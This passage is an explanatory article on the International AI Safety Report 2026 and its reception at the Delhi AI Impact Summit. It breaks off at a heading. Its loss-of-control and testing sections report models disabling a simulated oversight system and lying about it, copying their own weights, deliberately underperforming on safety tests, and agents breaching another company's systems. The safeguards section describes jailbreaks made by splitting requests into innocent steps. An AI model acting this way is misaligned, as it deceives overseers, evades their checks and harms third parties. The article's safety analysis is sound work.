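# The International AI Safety Report 2026 and the Delhi AI Impact Summit

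## Where the report and the Delhi summit came from

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how well the known ways of managing those risks work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. Thirteen days later, India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a gathering of heads of government, ministers and technology executives. It was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 with a summit on AI safety.

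The people behind the report promised in their launch release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), that its findings would inform the discussions in Delhi. This raises the question of whether the governments and companies at the summit used the report that experts had prepared for it. There was some reason to doubt beforehand that they would, because the summits had grown out of concern about AI safety but had been moving away from that subject since 2024.

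### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 people and a narrow agenda. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, coding and acting on a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, through misuse or loss of control, and were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

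They also wanted a common scientific account of these risks, and on the second day they agreed to support one. The UK government set out the terms in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio would chair a report with a "narrowly defined scope" on the latest research into frontier AI. It would summarise existing work rather than produce new work, and would appear before the next summit. The team has kept to that schedule since. An interim version came out in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit.

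Some participants at Bletchley were unhappy with the summit's focus on frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a range of views on which risks should come first. Many participants wanted governments to tackle existing harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, as urgently as the risks from frontier AI. Others raised the position of developing countries, which have little access to the technology but will still feel its effects.

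South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a study from a New Delhi defence think tank, calls it fair to criticise Seoul for diluting Bletchley's focus. But Seoul also produced some of the firmest safety promises of the series. Sixteen companies signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to use assessments such as the *International AI Safety Report* to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". The United States joined that statement, but China did not, and neither did India, the future host of the Delhi summit.

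The shift was much sharper in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, where economic opportunity became the main theme. The UK government had said that the first full report would inform "crucial discussions" there. A few days before the meeting, the newsletter Transformer published *Leaked*, an article containing a draft of the summit statement that barely mentioned AI risks. MP-IDSA judged that the final version gave AI safety only weak recognition. The United States and the UK both declined to sign the statement. The summit had a new edition of the report available but mostly passed over its subject, and the same could happen in Delhi a year later.

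India organised its own summit around three themes, or "sutras": People, Planet and Progress. Under these, as the Indian government explained in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), sat seven working areas, or "chakras":

- human capital, meaning skills and changes in work
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, which is largely about AI that uses fewer resources
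- democratising AI resources, such as computing power and data
- AI for economic development and social good

Safety was therefore one area in seven, and the Indian government described it mainly as transparency, accountability and countries learning from each other. The briefing contains nothing on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It also doesn't mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out five days before the Press Information Bureau issued the briefing. That omission may not mean much, since most of the briefing lists Indian programmes, but the briefing does give a fair idea of what the hosts wanted to talk about.

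There was a case for the wider agenda. Delhi was the first of these summits in the Global South, and more than 100 countries took part in the working groups, compared with the 28 that signed the declaration at Bletchley. For most of them, getting access to AI at all is a more pressing problem than developments in frontier AI.

### Who writes the report, and who controls it

Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people. The lead writers of the 2026 edition were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. The other writers came from universities, think tanks and research organisations in several countries.

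Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations, and to senior advisers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Civil-society groups and companies also read it. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so the developers of many of the systems under assessment saw the text before the public did. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate".

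The secretariat, which handles administration, is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and has more staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. According to the UK government (2025), the UK agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home for it. British officials help run the project and the Crown owns the copyright, but the British government does not decide what goes into the text.

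The report uses evidence from before December 2025, so it was already two months behind when it appeared, which is a real limitation in this field. The language systems it lists as examples include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the developers have since replaced all three. The team knows about the problem and put out two shorter updates between the two editions, the first in October 2025.

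Who has the final say, then? Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writing team, under the chair's leadership, jointly had "full discretion" over the content. The rules that the UK government published for the first edition, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), show what this looks like in practice. The chair makes the final decision on the scope, on the choice of writers and on the wording. The panel should meet at least twice during the work on a report, and the chair tries to bring its members to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. (The UK intended to review these rules before later editions, but the 2026 description is consistent with them.)

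Government delegates approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This is slow and gives every government a chance to soften a sentence, but the governments have then accepted the result. Bengio's team writes the International AI Safety Report without needing government approval. Governments can't water down its findings, but they haven't agreed to them either, so the delegations in Delhi were free to ignore the report.

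The writers also make no policy recommendations. The 2023 mandate was for the report to inform policy and leave the choice of policy to governments. The official documents do not argue for this rule at length. A likely reason for it is that the Bletchley countries had explicitly left room to regulate AI in different ways, and a report that favoured one approach would have lost some of its sponsors. Clare's rationale, in China Daily, is that policymakers should prioritise understanding the situation better, whatever their views on particular policies.

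The summit is harder to judge because the report has no list of recommendations to compare with the Delhi agreements. The most one can do is check whether the negotiators addressed the problems it describes.

### A narrower report for a wider summit

The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

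Bengio and colleagues made the change after what Bengio calls extensive consultation, and they give two reasons for it. One is the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but one that waits for proof may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, and Bengio and colleagues think a careful review is most useful there.

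The other reason is division of labour: the United Nations was setting up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the writers wanted to complement it and other assessments of AI's broader social effects. That makes sense in the long run, but the timing was awkward for Delhi. As Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, explains, the General Assembly established the 40-member panel in August 2025, but the members' terms began only on 12 February 2026, nine days after the safety report came out and four days before the summit opened. The panel's first report was ready by the summer, for a UN meeting in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Delegates in Delhi who wanted to know what the safety report's writers had found about bias or energy use had to go back to the previous year's edition.

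In one sense the narrower scope was a return to the original plan, since the 2023 mandate was for a report on frontier AI and the 2025 edition had gone beyond that. "Emerging risks" is also broader than it sounds, as the 2026 edition has sections on jobs and human autonomy as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Still, the report narrowed while the summit agenda widened, and it dropped some topics that India was promoting. The 2026 edition left out environmental impacts, although Planet had become one of the summit's three themes, and bias, although inclusion had its own working group. The clearest remaining overlaps were safety and the future of work. A minister who came to Delhi to talk about access, languages or energy would have found this edition less useful than the previous one, however good its science was.

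### The American absence

On the day the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, and the US Department of Commerce had backed the 2025 edition.

In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still listed an American nominee to the panel, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The United States is not among the nominating countries listed in the final report, and it is the only country to have dropped off the list since July.

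Bengio played down the refusal but acknowledged that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The refusal could not stop publication, because governments don't approve the text. But many of the leading AI developers are American, and the report would carry more weight with them if their government backed it.

The reason for the refusal is not known, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have been following a general policy of withdrawing from international undertakings. Circumstantial evidence supports the second explanation. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and it had refused to sign the Paris summit statement the year before. But it endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration later in February, so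 it was not rejecting every international text on AI. That makes an objection to this particular report somewhat more plausible, though the evidence is thin because officials would have acted in much the same way under either explanation.

According to a notice on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, including China and India, nominated panel members, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The other countries from Asia and the Pacific were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. The European countries were the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Ukraine. Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile nominated members from the Americas, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa. Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also nominated members. On the July 2025 list, China's nominee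 was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and India's was Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

The panel gave technical feedback only, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Press coverage often described the report as "backed by" 30 countries, which is too strong. India took part in the review through its nominee, Ravindran, but this did not oblige the Indian government to act on the findings when it hosted the summit.

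## What the report found about capabilities, risks and safeguards

The report found that AI systems improved quickly in 2025, that the evidence was much stronger for some risks than for others, and that safeguards helped but often failed. After another year of progress, some of the findings are out of date, especially those on how long AI systems can work alone and whether they can escape human control.

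### Capabilities

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold medal. Bengio and colleagues found that gains like this came increasingly from what developers do after a model's initial training, in which it learns patterns from large amounts of text and other data. Developers now train the model further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reward it for correct answers. They also let it use more computing power when it answers, so that it can work through intermediate steps first. This makes regulation harder, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers can now improve a model considerably without exceeding that amount.

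The main measurement for software is the "time horizon". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal and uses tools with little supervision. The study that Bengio and colleagues cite used 170 research and software tasks, from quick bug fixes to features that take days to build. In late 2025, the best agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. They succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, and less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continues, agents will complete tasks of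 several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

Agents have since improved much faster than the trend predicted. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If it had doubled every seven months from two and a half hours in 2025, it would have reached only about ten hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the new figure may be for a different success rate and METR has added much longer tasks, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

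The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Most of the growth in the report's coding figure, from under 10 minutes to half an hour, was in this range, so it probably overstated the progress made in 2025. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks get steadily harder, which makes the growth in 2026 more impressive.

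Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. In late 2025, leading models could answer graduate-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could keep an agent from completing its task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% about Ethiopian culture, a gap that mattered for a summit on inclusion.

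A year later, the models' clearest weakness is judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, so the method behind many of the recent gains probably also explains some of the jaggedness.

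Experts disagree about how long rapid progress will last. The report presents four OECD scenarios for 2030 and treats all of them as plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it would come about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Bigger training runs stop paying off, investment drops or computing power runs short | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
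| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but struggle to learn new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators on many professional tasks that take people a month | Training runs keep growing and new methods overcome current limits | Moore's law in computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad strategic goals | Major breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

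Software agents can already complete longer tasks than the first scenario projected, although its projection for reliability could still prove correct. The fourth scenario depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that progress would soon triple in pace, fitting six years' worth into two, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

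### Cyberattacks

The report's evidence on cyberattacks includes a result from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real software, and one AI system found 77% of them without human help. It also found some flaws that nobody had planted. The executive summary loosely describes the result as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which sounds like a share of all the flaws in the programs, a total that nobody knows. Competitors could also use conventional security tools, so the figure is for an AI model and its tools together.

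Other results were more mixed. One system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Many tests also let the model read a program's source code, which real attackers often can't do.

In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues found no report of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. In experiments, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

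The report does not settle whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe. Recorded attacks have risen, but better detection could account for some of the increase. The report also leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more, since both can use a tool that finds flaws. Defenders have the harder job in one respect, because a hospital or power company needs to know that a security tool is reliable before adopting it, while an attacker can just try it.

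### Biological weapons

The laboratory evidence here is more worrying, but the evidence on what would happen outside the laboratory is much weaker. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This matters because people usually acquire such practical knowledge only through hands-on work, and lacking it has been a barrier for novices.

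But answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out. Researchers test this with "uplift studies", in which some people work on a task with an AI model and others have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, though their samples were small and possibly unrepresentative. A more recent study reported by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers have to use stand-ins because a realistic experiment could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Even a well-run study therefore leaves uncertain how much a novice would gain, because they would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to complete the work.

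In 2025 three developers faced the evidence dilemma and chose to act early. They added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models would let a novice build a weapon, though none of them had shown that its model would. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as "high capability" in this area. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, and Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning.

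Specialised biological AI tools have far fewer protections. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Many are free to download and also useful for medicine, so restricting them would hinder medical work.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities. According to the report, loss of control would require a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

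The tendency could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which is one form of misalignment.

In more recent experiments, models came closer to the feared behaviour. Some models that were told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server.

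The report still concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", citing the gap between these experiments and real-world conditions. Agents failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Their attempts at deception usually failed or were detected.

That case is much weaker now. In July 2026 the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported. The same summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned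 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the report's three conditions.

This does not refute the report on its strict definition of loss of control, because people stopped the agents. The UN panel defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Like the report, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But a reader in February could reasonably have concluded that the danger lay with future systems, and within months agents had caused a serious breach at another company. That breach also makes the report's finding that AI could not yet carry out a cyberattack by itself look dated.

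The incident's implications for the future depend on its cause. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a problem they can fix. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide that they did so. In that case, better security would limit the damage but would not remove the cause.

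OpenAI has since used the incident to design a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single test, and the report gives good reasons not to rely too heavily on tests.

### Jobs and human autonomy

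About 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones involve tasks that AI could perform or assist with. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Several others found that employment fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations but held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations. Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment in the future, mainly because they disagree about whether it will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. The UN panel still considered the effect on jobs unclear in July 2026, according to Le Poidevin's coverage of its first report.

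There is less evidence on autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. "AI companions", chatbots designed for emotional engagement, have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, but others find that chatbots reduce it, and there is little long-term research.

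### Why tests fall short

Developers decide how much protection a model needs largely by testing it before release. The report's main criticism is that these tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the real world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found a shortcut to the right answers. Some faults appear only in use. For example, when researchers adjusted models to sound warmer, their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed.

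This problem is worse when a model can recognise a test. A safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards, and by 2025 leading models were regularly identifying test prompts as tests. While answering questions about dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might do badly on purpose so that the company would deploy it. In some experiments, models did score lower after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a good safety score alone whether the model is safe or has recognised the test. Penalising the behaviour in training is risky because the model may learn to hide it.

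Measuring capabilities has also become harder because evaluators are running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A safety rule that applied at, say, 24 hours would be very hard to enforce with an estimate this uncertain. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still wrote in the full title of their November post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

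### Layers of protection and open-weight models

Since no safeguard is reliable alone, the report favours using several at once, an approach known as defence-in-depth. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type, filter what the model produces and monitor accounts for misuse. Controls outside the AI system, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, add further layers. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three.

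The safeguards may not fail independently. Attackers can split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, which may defeat the model's training and the filters together. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Success rates were falling in 2025 but remained fairly high when an attacker could try ten times. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since raised the deeper problem that today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. Such an agent would look for a route through every layer, and the one-in-a-thousand figure would no longer be a useful estimate.

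Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lose several of these layers. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or recall it. But open weights also let researchers inspect a model, and they let people with little money adapt one to a local language or need, which was much of what India wanted from AI. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, capabilities similar to a closed model's will be available without its protections perhaps a year later. Removing dangerous material from the training data helps more than adding defences later, but the model can also lose some useful knowledge.

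### The companies' safety frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. These frameworks describe how the companies will manage risks as their models improve. Most rely on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, then the company will tighten security and restrict access.

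Most of the companies' frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The biological safeguards of 2025 followed from these frameworks. They differ considerably, though, in their responses to the most severe risks. Meta's calls for stopping development when a risk is critical, while NVIDIA's calls for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee.

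The companies' safety frameworks don't show that the risks are under control. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, they typically set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. There are no standard external audits, and a study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept them unevenly. The EU, California and South Korea have begun to turn some of these practices into law, but too recently for Bengio and colleagues to judge the results. An if-then commitment takes effect only when a test detects the dangerous capability, so the evaluation gap means that a company could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

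## How the report was presented and received in New Delhi

Methods for managing AI risks were improving more slowly than AI itself. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published the day the report came out, Bengio said this put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect any treaties from Delhi, but he hoped for informal coordination between countries, which he thought such summits help. By that standard the report could succeed without any leader announcing anything, although such success would be hard to see from outside.

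### What the British and Indian ministers promised

The International AI Safety Report 2026 opens with forewords by Bengio and two ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI and online safety, called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders" and wrote that he looked forward to the Delhi summit, "where this Report will be showcased". He argued that a shared understanding of AI builds trust, and that people who trust AI will use it.

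The other minister was Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister of electronics and information technology. He accepted much of the report's diagnosis, including that frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence. But he wanted governments to deal with these gaps "alongside innovation" and did not ask anyone to slow down. He wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness", and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. Computing power matters for safety because a country without it can't test a large model for itself and has to rely on the developer's claims.

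Vaishnaw, a senior minister in the host government, wrote a foreword to the report. The foreword did not commit India to anything, but his colleagues would have found it hard to claim that they didn't know about the report.

### The panel of 20 February

The fullest discussion of the report came the day after the leaders' plenary, in a session listed for 10:00 to 11:00. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio gave an overview and then joined a panel with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former US government official; and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland moderated.

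The panel was sympathetic to the report. Nelson and Tiedrich had been senior advisers to it, and Beaumont's institute helps to run its secretariat. Only Teo had no direct part in it. None of the five panelists came from India. Nobody disputed a finding, so the panelists' views on what governments should do with the findings are of more interest.

When Tiedrich asked what had changed most since 2025, Bengio chose the growing autonomy of AI agents. Chatbot users read each answer and decide what to do with it, but an agent may work for hours or days with its user's passwords and internet access, so people oversee much less of what it does. Bengio concluded that agents must become far more reliable before companies can deploy them safely. He also worried about agents interacting with each other, though he said it was early days and researchers had not studied this enough. The breach of Hugging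 Face a few months later made his concern about oversight look well founded.

Bengio also wanted the public and the media to stop thinking in terms of an "AGI moment", a single point at which AI reaches human level, or artificial general intelligence. AI capabilities are uneven, so a system can be skilled enough at one task to be dangerous in the wrong hands and "extremely stupid" at another. Evaluators should therefore assess each ability separately, and also examine what a system is inclined to do. If he is right, a government that waits to act until AI matches people at everything will be too late to guard against AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons.

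Teo used aviation to explain why a country that builds no frontier models should care about AI safety. Singapore doesn't build aircraft either, but it has a large air hub, so it has to care how other countries make aircraft, how airlines maintain them and how controllers manage the traffic. Similarly, a government that wants its people to use imported AI has an interest in whether it is safe.

Teo used a different aviation example at another session that day, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). An Airbus A380 creates such a blast on take-off that the next aircraft has to keep a greater distance. A transport minister can't guess that distance. Setting it takes research, then tests and simulations to check whether it still holds in a tropical thunderstorm. Airlines also need countries to set compatible distances. AI policy still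 has far to go by this comparison, because the report reviews the research but finds an evaluation gap, which means the tests are not yet good enough for a regulator to determine the equivalent of a safe distance.

She told the panel on the report that almost every policymaker she meets is upset about having to answer to constituents for harmful AI-generated images. She thought that South-East Asian governments should start with these images and cybersecurity, because otherwise the discussion "may feel too theoretical" and they would lose interest before they had learned to cooperate. Singapore had already passed a law requiring online services to remove such images once notified. She also warned that badly targeted rules can slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection.

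The report has sections on both of Teo's topics, so she disagreed with its more worried readers mainly about what to tackle first. Her approach is politically realistic, but governments could become good at dealing with the harms voters notice while making no preparations for less visible ones.

Nelson wanted a wide view of risk for another reason. Manipulation, job losses and the loss of control over one's own decisions are reaching societies at the same time, and she thought the combination was more dangerous for democracy than any one of them. This is plausible, but she offered no measure of how much the risks compound, and the report mostly assesses them one at a time. She also praised the report for keeping a broad scope, although the new edition had dropped bias and privacy. Bengio agreed with her about the wider social risks and said that, with so many people using AI, these could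 become catastrophic too, perhaps more slowly.

Beaumont, who was most concerned about cybersecurity, asked for many more independent evaluators. There are too few safety researchers for one organisation to do all the testing, so his institute has released Inspect, its evaluation software, for anyone to use. He also explained that tests can mislead, because a model's result may change if the evaluator lets it generate more text while working on a problem, and because evaluators learn less from a hacking puzzle than from an exercise on a simulated network.

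Tiedrich asked whether governments should do the evaluating or certified auditors should, as in accounting. Beaumont answered "all of the above" and wanted to keep the options open. Nelson didn't want to choose yet either, but she feared that everyone would go on evaluating in their own way unless researchers settled on a few standard methods. She suggested public funding and gave the example of the Human Genome Project, which in its early years spent 3% of its research budget on studying possible harms. The panel did not discuss how outside evaluators would get access to a model if its developer refused.

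### The missing policy options

Near the end of the session, Bengio said his project was missing "a step in between" the report's evidence and the decisions politicians would have to make. Scientists, economists and social scientists could describe several reasonable policies, including doing nothing, and explain what they would expect from each. They would not recommend any of them, because the choice depends on values and interests that politicians have to weigh.

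Nelson pointed out that the report's sections end with some implications for policymakers, but Bengio, the chair, acknowledged that these stop short of setting out options and their consequences. A minister could therefore accept everything in the report and still not know what the choices were. For example, a government convinced that tests before release are unreliable could require outside audits, make developers liable for damage, delay releases or wait for better tests.

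His proposal would be hard to carry out. Earlier in the session he had said that scientists advising policymakers should claim only what they are "totally sure about", but most AI laws are new and very few people are sure what they will do. Choosing which options to analyse would also be contentious. If the writers analysed a ban on open-weight models alongside milder measures, a government that depends on open models might object even though nobody had recommended the ban. The report had already lost the support of the United States even though it included no policy options.

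Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, in effect made a case for presenting evidence without recommending solutions. In Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026), the transcript of a UN session on the same day, he argued that people often disagree about solutions because they have never agreed on the problem. He was supporting the UN's new scientific panel, but his argument applies equally well to the safety report. It is less convincing for governments that already accept the problem, which are the ones Bengio's proposal would help most. In July 2026 he told UN News (2026) that the world still lacked the right tools for governing AI, nationally or internationally.

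### Other events in Delhi

On 18 February, Bengio spoke at a research symposium that the Indian government held at the summit venue. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an automated summary and therefore a weak source, he presented the report's findings on models that deceive people or behave differently when tested, then argued for a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without having goals of its own. The Indian government's account, NeGD's *India to Champion Edge AI Solutions with Real-World Impact* (2026), took its headline from Vaishnaw, who was promoting AI that runs on local devices instead of in distant data centres.

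On the same day, about 250 people attended AI Safety Connect Day, an invitation-only event at the Imperial Hotel. Bengio discussed the future of frontier AI there with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now campaigns on AI risk. Asianet Newsable reported that he said AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades". Cyrus Hodes, one of the organisers, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles and said he feared the topic was disappearing from their agendas too.

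The organisers also held a ministerial panel within the main summit on 20 February, the session where Teo talked about the A380. The moderator, former American envoy Eileen Donahoe, named the report as one of the foundations for international work on AI safety when she put a question to Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD. He replied by citing the OECD's own principles and its work on reporting AI incidents, but also said that developers should occasionally pause to test and audit their systems. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued that rules are only "strong on paper" if no agency can enforce them, which helps explain why Vaishnaw cared about institutional readiness.

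The report also had competition from the UN. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' programme, *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), lists a session on science from 10:30 to 11:25 on 20 February, which overlapped with the panel on the report. Bengio and Teo spoke at both, so at least one session can't have kept to its timetable. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, opened the UN session and promoted the UN's own scientific panel.

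### The leaders' speeches

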